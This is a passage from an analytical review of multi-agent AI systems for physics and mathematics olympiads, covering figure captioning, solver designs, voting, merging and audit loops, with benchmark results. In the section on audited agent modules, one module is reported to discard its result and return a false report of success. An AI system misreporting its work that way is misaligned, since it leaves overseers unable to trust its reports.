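| 2 | Text and image | 79.0% |
| 2 | With SVG added | 80.0% |
| 2 | With a prose transcription added | 83.0% |
| 3 | Text and image | 75.5% |
| 3 | Transcription without the image | 75.5% |
| 3 | Transcription and image | 78.0% |
| 3 | Transcription, SVG and image | 78.0% |
| 3 | Geometric parse and image | 76.5% |
| 4 | Image only | 54.0% |
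| 4 | Description without the image | 71.0% |
| 4 | Description and image | 73.5% |
| 4 | Transcription, SVG and image | 76.5% |
| 4 | Crop, copied text, SVG and transcription | 77.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the organisers graded with a language model, and the scores of nearly identical submissions differed by one to three questions, or 0.5 to 1.5 points. When that happened, the team reported the highest score, assuming that the grader sometimes rejects right answers but never accepts wrong ones. Even if that is true, keeping the highest score favours whichever set-up the team submitted most often.

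The difference in scores between SVG and a geometric parse is within this noise. The parse, which lists primitives such as points and lines and the relations between them, scored 76.5% on Level 3, and the SVG version scored 78.0%, a difference of three questions. The SVG version also included a prose transcription, which scored 78.0% without SVG. A stronger reason to use SVG is that it can represent circuits and plots, which a format built for plane geometry cannot.

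The gain of 23.5 points on Level 4 is much larger than the noise, but extraction may not account for all of it. Kwak and colleagues report 54.0% both for the raw image with the full solving stage and for GPT-5.5 answering alone in one pass. If both numbers come from the single-model run, the gain includes the benefit of the extra solvers. The three-solver stage beat GPT-5.5 alone by 8.5 points on Level 1, which has no figures, and by 13 points on Level 2 before any extraction. Subtracting either amount leaves roughly 10 to 15 points for extraction on Level 4, still the largest gain at any level.

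Another comparison suggests a smaller effect. On 149 problems where the answers at Levels 1 and 2 agreed, the system reached that answer 112 times from a text version of the Level 4 image and 106 times from the raw image.

Kwak and colleagues conclude that extraction helps in proportion to how much of the problem's information is only in the image. The Level 4 result fits this, but the results at the other levels fit it poorly. Level 3 images contain more of the information than Level 2 images, yet extraction raised the score by 2.5 points at Level 3 and 4 points at Level 2. They explain the small Level 3 gain by calling the figures largely redundant with the text, although Xiang and colleagues designed that level so that the quantities would have to come from the drawing. The Level 2 score of 83.0% is also odd, because it is higher than the system's 80.5% on Level 1, where all the information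 is already text. Some of the Level 2 gain is probably due to noise or clearer wording.

In one of their Level 3 examples, a coil rotates in a magnetic field, and only the figure shows that the field covers just one side of the axis. Working from the raw image, Claude Opus 4.8 missed this and calculated a peak voltage of 40 V and an average power of 36 W in the resistor. The correct peak voltage is half that, 20 V, and the correct power is a quarter, 9 W, because power is proportional to the square of the voltage. When given the prose transcription, which stated where the field was, all three solvers chose the right option.

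On Level 5, which consists of photographed problems, the extraction steps brought no measurable gain, and the final system gives the photograph to a single solver. The public test has only 30 such problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points and a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

### Captioning and aligning in MAPS

MAPS has a simpler perception stage, which does not check its output against the image. Its Interpreter writes a prose caption by answering questions about which elements and measurements are visible, how the elements are arranged, what connects them, and whether any symbol needs specialist knowledge to describe. For a diagram of an electric dipole, the caption described three points on a straight line, labelled −q, O and +q, with equal distances a on either side of O.

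The Aligner receives the caption, the background text and the question. It checks them for contradictions, mismatched contexts and omissions, then picks out the parts relevant to the question. This can help when, for example, the text calls a resistor R₁ and the caption calls it "the upper resistor". PhysicsMinions has no separate agent for this job.

The Aligner doesn't receive the diagram, so it can detect a wrong length in the caption only if the problem statement also gives that length. In the published equations, the Critic doesn't receive the diagram either, so it scores the caption without comparing the two. In the dipole example, it gave the caption 4 out of 5 and suggested specifying a coordinate system or angles, which concerns the caption's completeness, not its accuracy.

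Zhang and colleagues found that removing the Interpreter from MAPS cut its average score on OlympiadBench from 31.14% to 15.05%, the largest drop from removing any agent they tested. Removing the Aligner cut it to 20.28%. The Interpreter result is weaker evidence for captions than it seems, because in the published equations the Interpreter is the only agent that receives the diagram. Removing it leaves the other agents with no information from the figure, so the experiment compares a caption with nothing. Comparing a caption with the image itself would be more useful. GPT-4o scored 21.47% when it received the problems directly, more than MAPS did without its Interpreter.

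### What a description leaves out

An auditor can check a written description of a figure line by line, several solvers can work from the same copy, and a person can later find the value that caused an error. A model that answers directly from an image may leave no record of what it read. However, anything the description omits is lost to every later stage, unless the solver also sees the image.

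Some omissions result from the format. The Visual Studio records a curve's height at the labelled ticks and at notable points, so a solver that needs the height halfway between two ticks must estimate it from neighbouring values. That works for a straight line like the one in the spring problem but can fail on a sharply bent curve. Others occur because it is hard to know in advance which details will matter. In a 2025 IPhO question reproduced in *P1-VL*, contestants must measure the radius of bubbles in a figure and estimate their speed. A description that mentions only several rising bubbles would be accurate but would omit the size needed to answer the question.

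The quality of the description can matter more than the ability of the solver. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) won the previous year's SeePhys challenge with a system that writes captions. In *Multimodal Reasoning for Science*, they tested several combinations of models on 200 questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 55.5% correctly when it saw the images. When it was given captions instead, it answered 32.0% correctly with those from the weaker GPT-4o and 59.0% with those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

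Giving the solver both the caption and the image usually helps a little. It raised o3's score from 59.0% to 60.5% in that test, and from 63.5% to 65.5% with a stricter caption format. In the experiments of Kwak and colleagues, it added 2.5 points on both Level 3 and Level 4. Each difference is only three to five questions out of 200, but all four are gains. The difference can be much larger when the caption has to convey the whole problem. On a version of the geometry benchmark MathVerse that puts the question inside the image, o3 scored 60.3% from its own captions alone and 75.6% with the images as well.

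However, adding the image to the caption can lower accuracy. On another version of MathVerse, o3 scored 76.3% with captions written by the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 60.0% when it also received the images. With the same captions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.9% to 59.0%. Liang and colleagues don't explain these drops, but the images may cause the less careful reasoning that visual input tends to produce. Designers need to test both options with their own captioner and solver.

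The alternative is to train the base model to reason better from figures, which would reduce the need for a description. Rewarding correct answers may not be enough to achieve this. Xiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by reinforcement learning on about 8,000 physics problems that require the figure, then repeated the training with every image replaced by a black rectangle. Accuracy on Level 4 rose from 6.4% to 10.8% with the real images and to 13.0% with the black ones. The gap between Levels 1 and 4 widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 with the real images and 7.9 with the black ones. The model had apparently become better at physics problems in general, or at exploiting patterns in their wording, but not at using figures.

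Training on the reasoning itself looks more promising. *Reading, Not Thinking* closed the gap for text shown as images by training on the images paired with reasoning that models had written for the text versions. P1-VL, a large model trained on olympiad problems with their figures, can also do without captions. It averaged 39.3 points on HiPhO on its own, while its text-only counterpart averaged 38.4 with captions and the PhysicsMinions agents.

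## How solver modules work and how one answer is chosen

A solver receives the question, along with any description of its figures, and writes a derivation and an answer. The physics and mathematics solvers in a system often run on the same base model, so developers can specialise them by giving each one different instructions, documents containing domain knowledge, or tools. They can also give a solver a different base model. Instructions take little effort to write but add no information that the model lacks, while documents and tools can add some. A different base model tends to make different mistakes, which helps when several solvers answer the same question and the system has to return one answer.

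### SciAgent's four Workers

SciAgent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro by default, so its four Worker Systems differ in their instructions, their tools and the order in which their agents act.

The mathematics Worker has three agents. A Generator writes a complete solution, an Improver revises it, and a Reviewer looks for errors. If the Reviewer finds one, the solution goes back for correction. The cycle ends when the solution has passed a set number of reviews. The agents don't use tools during the derivation, because an olympiad mathematics problem is a short text with nothing to measure. Besides raising a concern about the context window, Li and colleagues argue that a proof has to be coherent as a whole.

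Physics problems break more naturally into steps, and tools can help with some of them, so the physics Worker uses a ReAct loop. Its Generator reasons and writes code, an Image Analyser reads figures, a Reviewer checks physical consistency, and a Summarizer assembles the answers to the sub-questions.

The chemistry Worker uses the same kind of loop with seven agents. One recognises molecules in text or images, one recalls chemical principles, and one breaks reactions into smaller parts. Another checks molecular structures written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. This check can catch a string that does not describe a possible molecule, but it would not catch CO, which is methanol, in a problem about ethanol, so the Reviewer still has to check the chemistry. The fourth Worker handles mid-level examination questions with a simpler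 team of agents that generate answers, break down problems, read images and review the work.

Li and colleagues did not test mathematics with a tool loop or physics with an uninterrupted cycle, so they support their choice of designs with argument, not experiment. The results show only that each design can work. The mathematics Worker scored 36 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, solving five of the six problems completely. The physics Worker scored a reported 25.0 out of 30 on the 2025 IPhO theory paper, although the part marks for the first problem add up to 8.8, not the printed 9.6, which would make the total 24.2. Either physics total is above the average gold medallist's 23.4. The chemistry Worker has no comparable score, and Li and colleagues say it has not reached gold-medal level.

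### The Logic Studio in PhysicsMinions

PhysicsMinions shows that a physics solver can do well without a tool loop. Its Logic Studio handles physics much as SciAgent handles mathematics. A Solver writes a full solution, and an Introspector improves it before any auditor checks it.

The Solver has to write its solution in two parts. The first is a summary that states whether the solution is complete or partial, gives the final answer and sketches the method. If the solution is partial, the summary lists only the results that the Solver has rigorously established. The second part is the full derivation, with every equation written out. For the spring problem, the summary would state that the solution is complete, give the answer as 0.63 s, and mention that the stiffness comes from the graph and the period from the standard formula. The derivation would show each substitution.

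This format lets an auditor name the exact line that is wrong. It also gives the Solver an alternative to inventing a final answer when it gets stuck. The Introspector concentrates on derivations, arithmetic and consistency. It can reject an item in an auditor's bug report, but it must then add an explanation to the solution so that the next check does not repeat the misunderstanding. After repeated failures, the Solver starts again with a new solution. Yu and colleagues tested other parts of the system separately but not this format, so its contribution to the score is unknown.

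### Supplying knowledge and tools

In MAPS, by Zhang and colleagues, the Scholar provides notes on domain knowledge that the Solver uses in its derivation. For a problem about an electric dipole, the notes might include Coulomb's law and the rule for adding the fields of two charges. The Scholar and the Solver both run on GPT-4o, so the notes can supply information that the model could already produce but might not have used. If GPT-4o gets a formula wrong, the Scholar's notes can present the error to the Solver as fact.

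Tools can supply what the base model lacks. In *Physics Supernova*, a single manager agent solves the problem itself and writes code to call tools when it chooses. The ImageAnalyzer sends a high-resolution figure to a vision model to get a specific measurement. The AnswerReviewer looks for likely types of error and identifies the faulty expression. A third tool summarises progress. The manager and all three tools run on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

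The team removed the two main tools one at a time and ran each version five times on the 2025 IPhO theory problems. Human experts, including former olympiad medallists, marked the answers. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across runs for the totals.

| Set-up | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.02 | 6.08 | 8.40 | 23.5 ± 0.8 |
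| Without ImageAnalyzer | 8.58 | 5.98 | 8.26 | 22.8 ± 0.6 |
| Without AnswerReviewer | 8.62 | 5.54 | 8.26 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 8.46 | 5.30 | 7.66 | 21.4 ± 1.1 |

With five runs each, the standard error of the difference between the full system and either reduced version is about 0.45 points. Removing the AnswerReviewer lowered the score by 1.1 points, about two and a half standard errors, so the module probably helped. Removing the ImageAnalyzer lowered it by 0.7 points, about one and a half standard errors, which could be chance.

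The evidence for the ImageAnalyzer is stronger on the task it was built for. One question requires the positions of three peaks in a spectrum, at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz. Gemini typically read them as 0.05, 0.16 and 0.28 MHz when it received the figure along with the rest of the problem. A separate call to the ImageAnalyzer reduced the average error from 0.015 to 0.004 MHz. The full system scored 2.46 out of 3 on that part of the exam, compared with 2.06 for Gemini alone. But on another part of the same problem that also needs accurate measurements, Gemini alone scored slightly higher than the full system, with 2.28 against 2.20.

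The largest effect came from a tool that supplies information, the computational reference service WolframAlpha. The team wrote ten problems that depend on reference data, such as the specific enthalpy of water at 650 K and 15 megapascals. The system answered 3,046 kJ/kg without WolframAlpha and 2,869 with it, where the correct value is 2,868.6. Across the ten problems, WolframAlpha raised the number of answers accurate to three digits from three to nine. The team chose problems that such a service can answer, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary olympiad questions, which supply most of the constants they need.

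### Retrieval and repair in Eigen-1

To look something up, a solver usually has to stop reasoning, write a query, read the results and then resume. *Eigen-1* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra steps and tokens a "tool tax". It gives the example of a population genetics problem that needs the formula θ = 4Nμ, where θ measures genetic diversity, N is the effective population size and μ is the mutation rate. One model misremembered the formula as θ = 2Nμ, which doubles the estimate of N. Another looked up the correct formula but failed to apply it to the original problem.

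Eigen-1 retrieves information while the solver is writing, and it uses DeepSeek-V3.1 as its base model. The team presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as *Eigen-Agent* (2026).

1. Five Proposers each write a solution. A Monitor reads the reasoning in blocks of 512 characters, each overlapping the last by 128, and looks for signs that the Proposer is missing a fact.
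2. When the Monitor finds one, a Querier turns the uncertain passage into a few search terms for a database of scientific papers. An Injector condenses the results and writes them into the Proposer's reasoning.
3. A Corrector makes local repairs to each solution without seeing the others.
4. Each solution in turn becomes the anchor, and a model repairs it using the other four as references. The repairs can fill in missing steps, correct arithmetic, replace a weak method or make the explanation clearer.
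5. An evaluator scores every solution and sends the weak ones back to the Corrector with suggestions. This repeats until all of them pass or the system reaches a limit.
6. A Ranker picks one solution as the final answer.

The fourth step can change an answer, as it did in a problem about the easiest way to process 500,000 photographs of insects on flowers. The researchers need to identify every pollinator and count the flowers it feeds on. One candidate solution was to use an image classifier, based on a comparison of the listed processing times. According to another, the listed classifiers can't identify several insects in one picture or count flowers. The repaired solution left out the comparison of times and used manual processing, the only option that would produce the required data.

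The fifth step spends more computing on solutions that look weak. The evaluator scores logic, answer and explanation from 0 to 5 and combines them as

q = 0.2 × logic + 0.6 × answer + 0.2 × explanation.

A solution passes if it scores at least 3. The answer has the largest weight, but a solution with 5 for logic, 5 for explanation and only 2 for the answer still gets 3.2 and passes. A well-written solution with a doubtful answer can therefore pass without further repair.

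On 149 expert-checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Eigen-1 answered 48.3% correctly. SciMaster, the best competing agent system, scored 34.9%, and xAI's Grok-4 alone scored 30.2%. Eigen-1's lead was smaller on two other benchmarks. It scored 69.6% against 66.3% on hard biology questions from SuperGPQA, and 54.7% against 51.7% on TRQA, which tests the use of scientific literature.

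The ablations show where the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam came from.

| Configuration | Correct | Tokens (thousands) | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Proposers with web search only | 25.3% | 483.6 | 43.4 |
| The same, with ordinary searches of the papers | 41.4% | 470.6 | 94.8 |
| Full system | 48.3% | 218.9 | 53.4 |
| Full system without Monitor, Querier and Injector | 48.5% | 461.3 | 95.3 |
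| Full system without repair from references | 44.8% | 234.1 | 53.5 |
| Full system without quality-dependent iteration | 43.7% | 214.0 | 52.9 |

Access to the papers improved accuracy the most, by 16.1 points. Without them, five Proposers with a Corrector and a Ranker did worse than Grok-4 alone. Retrieving during the reasoning did not improve accuracy, since the version without the Monitor and its two helpers scored 48.5%. That version took a similar number of steps, so it presumably fell back on ordinary searches. The Monitor did halve the number of tokens used. Repair from references and quality-dependent iteration added 3.5 and 4.6 points, or about five and seven questions out of 149. Both gains could be partly due to chance.

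### Voting on physical values

When solvers disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing an answer. Kwak and colleagues studied this choice on the 200 text-only Level 1 problems of SeePhys Pro, where misread figures can't affect the result. In their system, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve each problem independently. Using models from three companies makes it less likely that they all make the same mistake. An earlier version had two Gemini solvers, and replacing one with a model from another company improved accuracy.

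A step called the Canonicalizer then uses GPT-5.5 to compare the answers by physical value, ignoring differences in units, notation and rounding. If an answer is missing or malformed, a small model first extracts it from the reasoning. When at least two answers agree, GPT-5.5 writes the shared value in a standard form with SI units.

If no two answers agree, the system starts what Kwak and colleagues call a debate, although the solvers never reply to each other. A separate call to Gemini checks whether each solution is fully correct. The system discards any solution that Gemini rejects or marks as uncertain, and the solvers read the remaining solutions before trying again. If no two answers agree after two rounds, GPT-5.5 picks one.

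| Set-up on Level 1 | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.720 |
| Three solvers, with GPT-5.5-Pro breaking ties | 0.795 |
| Three solvers, with the Canonicalizer and no GPT-5.5-Pro | 0.805 |
| Majority answers as the solvers wrote them | 0.745 |
| The same majority answers in standard form | 0.795 |

Much of the rise from 0.720 to 0.795, or 15 questions, may come from formatting rather than from the three solvers and the vote, which Kwak and colleagues credit for it. The last two rows show that rewriting the same answers in standard form raised the score by ten questions, because the automatic grader was sensitive to format. Kwak and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5.5's answers were also rewritten before it scored 0.720. If they were not, only five of the 15 questions reflect better answers, which is not much more than the noise in the grading.

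Further rounds of debate added no net correct answers. The premium tie-breaker, GPT-5.5-Pro, was also unnecessary. The system originally compared answers as strings of characters, which produced 63 apparent ties. In about 58 of them, the answers had the same value in different notation, such as a fraction typed on one line or typeset with a bar. Once the Canonicalizer recognised equal values, the system did at least as well without GPT-5.5-Pro and saved $60–70 per run.

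An even stronger model, Claude Fable 5, added no correct answers when it took over the hardest disputed problems. Kwak and colleagues conclude that about 0.80 is the limit of the base models' ability. But there were only about five real ties, so a perfect tie-breaker could have added at most about five correct answers. Most of the remaining mistakes must be cases where at least two solvers agreed on a wrong answer, which never reach a tie-breaker. When two solvers agreed, they were right about 83% of the time. The team never had GPT-5.5-Pro or Fable 5 solve the whole set, so the experiment does not show how well either would do alone.

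Voting does help when one solver makes a mistake that the others don't, because they can outvote it. For example, in a problem about a block passing through a slot in a rotating platform, GPT-5.5 derived the correct angular velocity but then decided that a later condition made the problem impossible and answered that no solution existed.

A majority of models can also outvote a correct answer. In the 30 photographed problems of Level 5, some answer options appear only in the figure. GPT-5.5 and Claude gave the value they had calculated, while Gemini gave the letter of the option, as the grader required. The other two outvoted Gemini, and the three together scored about 0.50, compared with 0.933 for Gemini alone.

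### Merging solutions in rounds

Many olympiad questions ask for a derivation or a sketch, and examiners give marks for individual steps. Voting does not suit these questions. A model can instead read several solutions and write a better one.

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) uses this method with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the second of the exam's three problems, the model writes four independent solutions to each sub-problem. It checks two of them for errors and merges them into one corrected solution, then does the same with the other two. Finally, it merges the two corrected solutions, for a total of seven calls per sub-problem. The result becomes part of the context for the next sub-problem, so an early error could cause errors in all the later ones.

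The other two problems require measurements from figures, and for those the agent merges only two solutions. A separate component takes each measurement three times, and it can estimate by eye or write a Python program that locates points in the image. It uses the median to limit the effect of an occasional large error, such as when the program detects the wrong object.

Huang ran the agent five times on each problem, and human graders gave every final solution full marks. No one had previously reported a perfect score by an AI system on this exam paper. The initial solutions were less reliable. In one sub-problem of the second problem, 5 of the 20 gave the force on a mass the wrong sign, so that it pushed the mass towards the centre instead of away from it. Another 5 of the 20 made a sign error in the next sub-problem while copying the correct result. Huang suspects that the model added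 the minus sign because its training included so many springs, where the force does point back towards the centre.

Merging corrected all of these errors. Huang's explanation is that finding the mistake is easier when a model has two conflicting solutions than when it has one and must decide whether it is right. If each initial solution has a 25% chance of error, the errors are independent, and merging always keeps the correct sign when at least one solution has it, the chances of getting both sub-problems right are

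- 0.75² = 56% with one solution,
- (1 − 0.25²)² = 88% with two,
- (1 − 0.25⁴)² = 99% with four.

The 88% is close to Huang's estimate that a lighter agent that merges two solutions would get a perfect score on the second problem about 90% of the time. Huang gives no dollar figures but says the lighter agent would cost less than half as much, which is consistent with it making three calls per sub-problem instead of seven.

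The perfect score calls for some caution because the model may have seen the problems and the published solutions during training. The exam took place in July 2025, and Google released the model in February 2026. Its stated knowledge cutoff is January 2025, but Huang points out that later stages of training can include newer material. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Physics Supernova* used, came out before the exam.

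The test conditions also differed from earlier ones. Huang converted the exam papers by hand, cropped the figures, split double figures, and corrected three errors in the official material. Under the grading rules, an exact description could replace a drawing, and minor skipped steps were not penalised. These choices are reasonable and documented, but they make a direct comparison with the 23.5 points of *Physics Supernova* unfair.

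Merging can also make answers worse when the model can't tell which solution is better. Yu and colleagues tested Self-MoA, which prompts one model in several ways and combines the outputs, on the open model Intern-S1. Intern-S1's score on the Nordic-Baltic olympiad fell from 23.0 to 16.9 out of 43.5. Its score on the IPhO hardly changed, going from 15.9 to 15.8.

### Recognising a correct candidate

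Generating a correct answer and recognising it are separate abilities. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. Their teams of three models use a few training problems to learn strategies for organising a discussion, such as assigning one member to check whether the group has overlooked a good argument. On a new problem, the team runs up to ten of these strategies, and one member reads the resulting solutions and picks an answer.

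On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, the team produced at least one correct solution for 87.9% of problems but chose a correct answer for only 72.8%. On five benchmarks of mathematics and physics, a different team produced at least one correct solution for 75.2% of problems and chose a correct answer for 66.7%. Selection errors therefore lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points on the first group of benchmarks and 8.5 on the second.

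The difference may arise because a mathematical derivation is easier to check than a claim about a specialised fact. To test this, Pappu and colleagues showed a panel of ten other models a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and recorded how often they chose the correct one. Teams tended to improve more over their strongest member on benchmarks where the panel chose correctly more often (rank correlation 0.90). However, the comparison covers only eight benchmarks, and a correlation does not show that easier checking caused the improvement.

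Agreement among solvers is another possible signal. Tang and colleagues compared agreement among Eigen-1's Proposers with the accuracy of their answers. Accuracy rose with agreement in both reasoning tasks (slope 0.85) and tasks that depend on retrieving facts (slope 0.37). They conclude that a system should look for consensus in reasoning tasks but preserve diversity in retrieval tasks. The data only partly support this conclusion. Agreement is a weaker signal for retrieval, but the slopes don't suggest that disagreement is better.

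### Whether named roles do distinct work

A module's name does not guarantee that the module affects the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an open-source agent system in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*. The system's documentation lists 25 modules named after ideas in cognitive science, such as causal reasoning and theory of mind. They used language-model agents to read the code and trace whether each module's computed value affects the system's behaviour or the content it returns.

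None of the 25 modules influenced what the system did next. For 18 of them, the value never reached any output. Four others contributed only decorative text or unused metadata. Two did some real computation, but the system discarded the result or replaced it with a false report of success. The last one ended in a working call to a language model, but the software ignored seven intermediate results it had computed before the call.

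Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of these modules and one from a second system. They pre-registered 61 criteria before collecting the data and confirmed 53 of them. The causal reasoning module identified the direction of cause and effect correctly half the time, no better than chance. A module that was supposed to combine information from the others gave the same score for 200 different inputs. No experiment contradicted the reading of the code.

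They also repaired two modules to check that their method could distinguish a broken module from a useless one. A planner that had solved 1 of 36 test tasks solved all 36 after two rounds of repairs. Connecting a discarded calculation in the other module cut its error by 52%, although this was a single training run on a task chosen to suit it.

These results do not show that about 70% of modules in agent systems do nothing. Chen and colleagues did not choose the system as a representative sample, and they tested only one module in the second system. That module's mathematics worked, but a missing table entry disconnected it from its significance test. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how reliably the language-model agents read the code, and that reading was the only basis for the verdicts on 14 of the 25 modules, including nine of the 18 that failed outright.

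The scientific systems are also built differently. Most of the audited modules were ordinary code, such as keyword counts and fixed tables, whose results could easily go unused. In PhysicsMinions or MAPS, each agent's text goes into the next agent's prompt, so it at least has a chance to affect the answer. Researchers can still test these systems in the same way, by removing or changing a module's output and checking whether the answer changes. The ablations of Physics Supernova and Eigen-1 do this in a simple form, but Li and colleagues' experiments on SciAgent include no such test.

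A role can also be useful without its own agent. Pappu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini play every role in the mathematics and physics team's strategies in turn, with about the same total computing budget as the team. It averaged 58.7%, compared with 66.7% for the team of three different models. Three copies of o3-mini sharing the roles averaged 56.0%, no better than one copy playing them all, so the team's advantage in that test came from combining different models. That advantage nearly disappeared on the knowledge and logic benchmarks, where the mixed team averaged 72.8% and its strongest member, playing every role itself, averaged 72.1%.

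## How an audit loop runs

Once a solver has written a candidate answer, an audit loop determines whether the system returns, revises or discards it. PhysicsMinions is a good example because Yu and colleagues published the pseudocode of its loop and the full instructions given to its auditors. Its two auditors form the Review Studio.

### What the two auditors check

The physics auditor goes first and checks the solution for basic mistakes, such as errors in converting centimetres to metres or electronvolts to joules, and wrong constants, such as using g = 9.8 m/s² when the problem specifies 10. It then looks for assumptions that the problem does not support, and for formulas applied to the wrong kind of quantity, such as a force treated as an energy. It should accept harmless assumptions, such as an ideal string. It returns PASS or FAIL and quotes the faulty text for every issue.

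The general auditor makes checks that apply in any subject. It first compares the answer with the question, since the solver may have skipped a sub-question, given a formula where the problem asks for a number, or found a maximum instead of a minimum. The auditor then goes through the derivation step by step, looking for invalid inferences, missing steps and arithmetic errors. When it finds an error, it skips the later steps that depend on it but still checks any independent parts. One bug report can therefore list several unrelated errors, but the auditor may not find errors in the skipped steps until the next audit.

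Both auditors must report faults without correcting them or solving the problem again. Their instructions don't mention the figure, so they are unlikely to catch a misread value.

Separating the two sets of checks makes the system easier to adapt to other sciences. In the version used for *P1-VL*, the software detects whether a problem is in physics, chemistry or biology, then selects matching solver instructions and a matching first auditor. The other agents stay the same. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division for problems from the International Chemistry Olympiad, with a Chem-Auditor followed by a General-Auditor. Its benchmark requires molecules to be written as SMILES strings instead of drawn, which gives the auditors text to check.

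### The loop step by step

With the default settings, PhysicsMinions works as follows.

1. The perception module describes any figure, and the Solver writes a first solution. The software sets two counters to zero, one for consecutive passes and one for consecutive failures.
2. The Introspector improves the solution.
3. The physics auditor checks it. If it fails, the software skips the general auditor and goes to step 6.
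4. The general auditor checks it. If it fails, the software goes to step 6.
5. If both auditors pass the solution, the software adds one to the passes and resets the failures to zero. After two consecutive passes, the system returns the solution as its final answer. Otherwise, it goes back to step 2.
6. After a failure, the Introspector revises the solution using the bug report. The software resets the passes to zero and adds one to the failures. After two consecutive failures, the Solver writes a new solution from scratch and both counters return to zero. The system then goes back to step 2.

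The loop runs at most five times. Not counting the perception stage, a solution that passes at once takes seven model calls, one for the Solver and three in each of two cycles. If the general auditor fails the solution in all five cycles, the total is 23.

The Introspector rewrites the solution at the start of every cycle, so the two passes apply to different versions. Each auditor has therefore passed the final version only once, with no second audit to catch an error introduced by the last rewrite.

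The limit of five cycles appears only as a comment in the pseudocode, and Yu and colleagues don't specify what the system returns when it reaches the limit. This could happen often on hard problems. For example, if the verdicts alternate between pass and fail, the solution never gets two passes or two failures in a row. The exam scores depend partly on what the system does at the limit. It could submit its latest draft, which might earn some marks, or report that it has no reliable answer, which might be more useful to a scientist.

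The general auditor's verdict can also be ambiguous because it is a free-form sentence. One example in the auditor's instructions calls a solution "partially valid but incomplete". The loop needs a pass or a fail, but the pseudocode doesn't include a rule for converting the sentence into either.

### A question that needed both auditors

Yu and colleagues trace the loop on question Q3-A6 of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, which is worth 1.1 points. The open model Intern-S1 scored 0.2 points on it working alone.

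With the agents, the physics auditor found that a characteristic time, τ, had the wrong unit, and the Introspector substituted the correct variable. The general auditor then found that the solution had wrongly treated a quantity, q_a, as varying with time, which made its derivation of another quantity, n_c, invalid. The Introspector derived n_c again, and the new solution earned the full 1.1 points.

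The account doesn't quite match the published algorithm. The solution failed the physics audit and then the general audit, so after two consecutive failures the Solver should have discarded it and started again. Either the solution passed a complete audit between the two failures, or the program that Yu and colleagues ran used a looser restart rule than their pseudocode.

### One auditor or two, and how many passes

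Yu and colleagues tested parts of the loop with Intern-S1 on the same olympiad's theory problems. The system scored 20.8 with both auditors, higher than with either one alone. They conclude that the two auditors complement each other, which is plausible, but the higher score could also come from doing more checking. Running the general auditor twice would have shown whether the physics checks matter or whether any second check would help.

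A simpler method, Self-Refine, has one model criticise and revise its own answer three times. It scored 18.6 on this exam, compared with 15.9 for Intern-S1 alone. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require separate auditors or a rule for accepting answers.

The team also varied the number of consecutive passes required from one to five, and two gave the best score. On question Q3-A6, requiring three passes used about 1.9 times as many tokens as requiring two, and requiring five used about 3.2 times as many. If every audit passed, token use would rise by a factor of at most 1.5 for three passes and 2.5 for five, so the stricter rules probably led to extra revisions.

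Yu and colleagues suggest that higher requirements reduce the score by causing overthinking. The limit on cycles could be another reason, though they don't say whether they raised it for this test. If it stayed at five, a solution that needed five passes would have to pass every audit, so a single false rejection would leave the system without an accepted answer.

### How other loops differ

Other systems use the same basic cycle but check different things and stop under different conditions. The table compares PhysicsMinions and two other systems already described with two new ones. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses a single model to solve IMO problems. *MASRubric* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits the messages agents send each other.

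| Loop | What the auditor checks | Where failed work goes | When the loop stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicsMinions | The physics, then the logic and calculations | To the Introspector, then to the Solver after two consecutive failures | After two consecutive passes or five cycles |
| IMO pipeline | Every step of a proof | Back to the model with a bug report | After five passes, or if serious errors persist |
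| SciAgent's mathematics Worker | The whole solution | To a correction aimed at the error | After a set number of passes |
| MAPS | Four stages, each scored out of 5 | To the stage with the lowest score | When all four stages score 5 |
| MASRubric | Each agent's message, against up to five criteria | To the agent that wrote the message | When the message meets 60% of the criteria, or after three revisions |

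### A loop for olympiad proofs

PhysicsMinions adapted its Solver's instructions from Huang and Yang's pipeline, in which the same model does every job without web search, code or other tools.

1. **Solve.** The model writes a proof. The instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews its work and continues it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for thinking in one call, and it nearly always used them all in the first step. The second call gives it another allowance.
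3. **Verify.** Acting as a grader, the model checks every step and writes a bug report. It calls a false statement or invalid inference a critical error, and stops checking anything that depends on it. It calls a step without enough support a justification gap. In that case it assumes that the step is true and checks the rest.
4. **Review the bug report.** The model removes objections that are mistaken. This step is optional.
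5. **Correct.** The model fixes the errors and fills the gaps. Where it disagrees with an objection, it rewrites the passage to make it clearer. The proof then returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the check five times. It rejects the proof if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

The grader separates critical errors from gaps, so a small omission doesn't end the check early. The category also indicates what kind of repair to make, since a gap may need only a few more lines while a critical error may need a new approach. Reviewing the bug report protects a correct proof from unnecessary changes. Huang and Yang say that their grader seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags steps that mathematicians would accept as obvious. They base this on experience and did not measure the grader's error rate.

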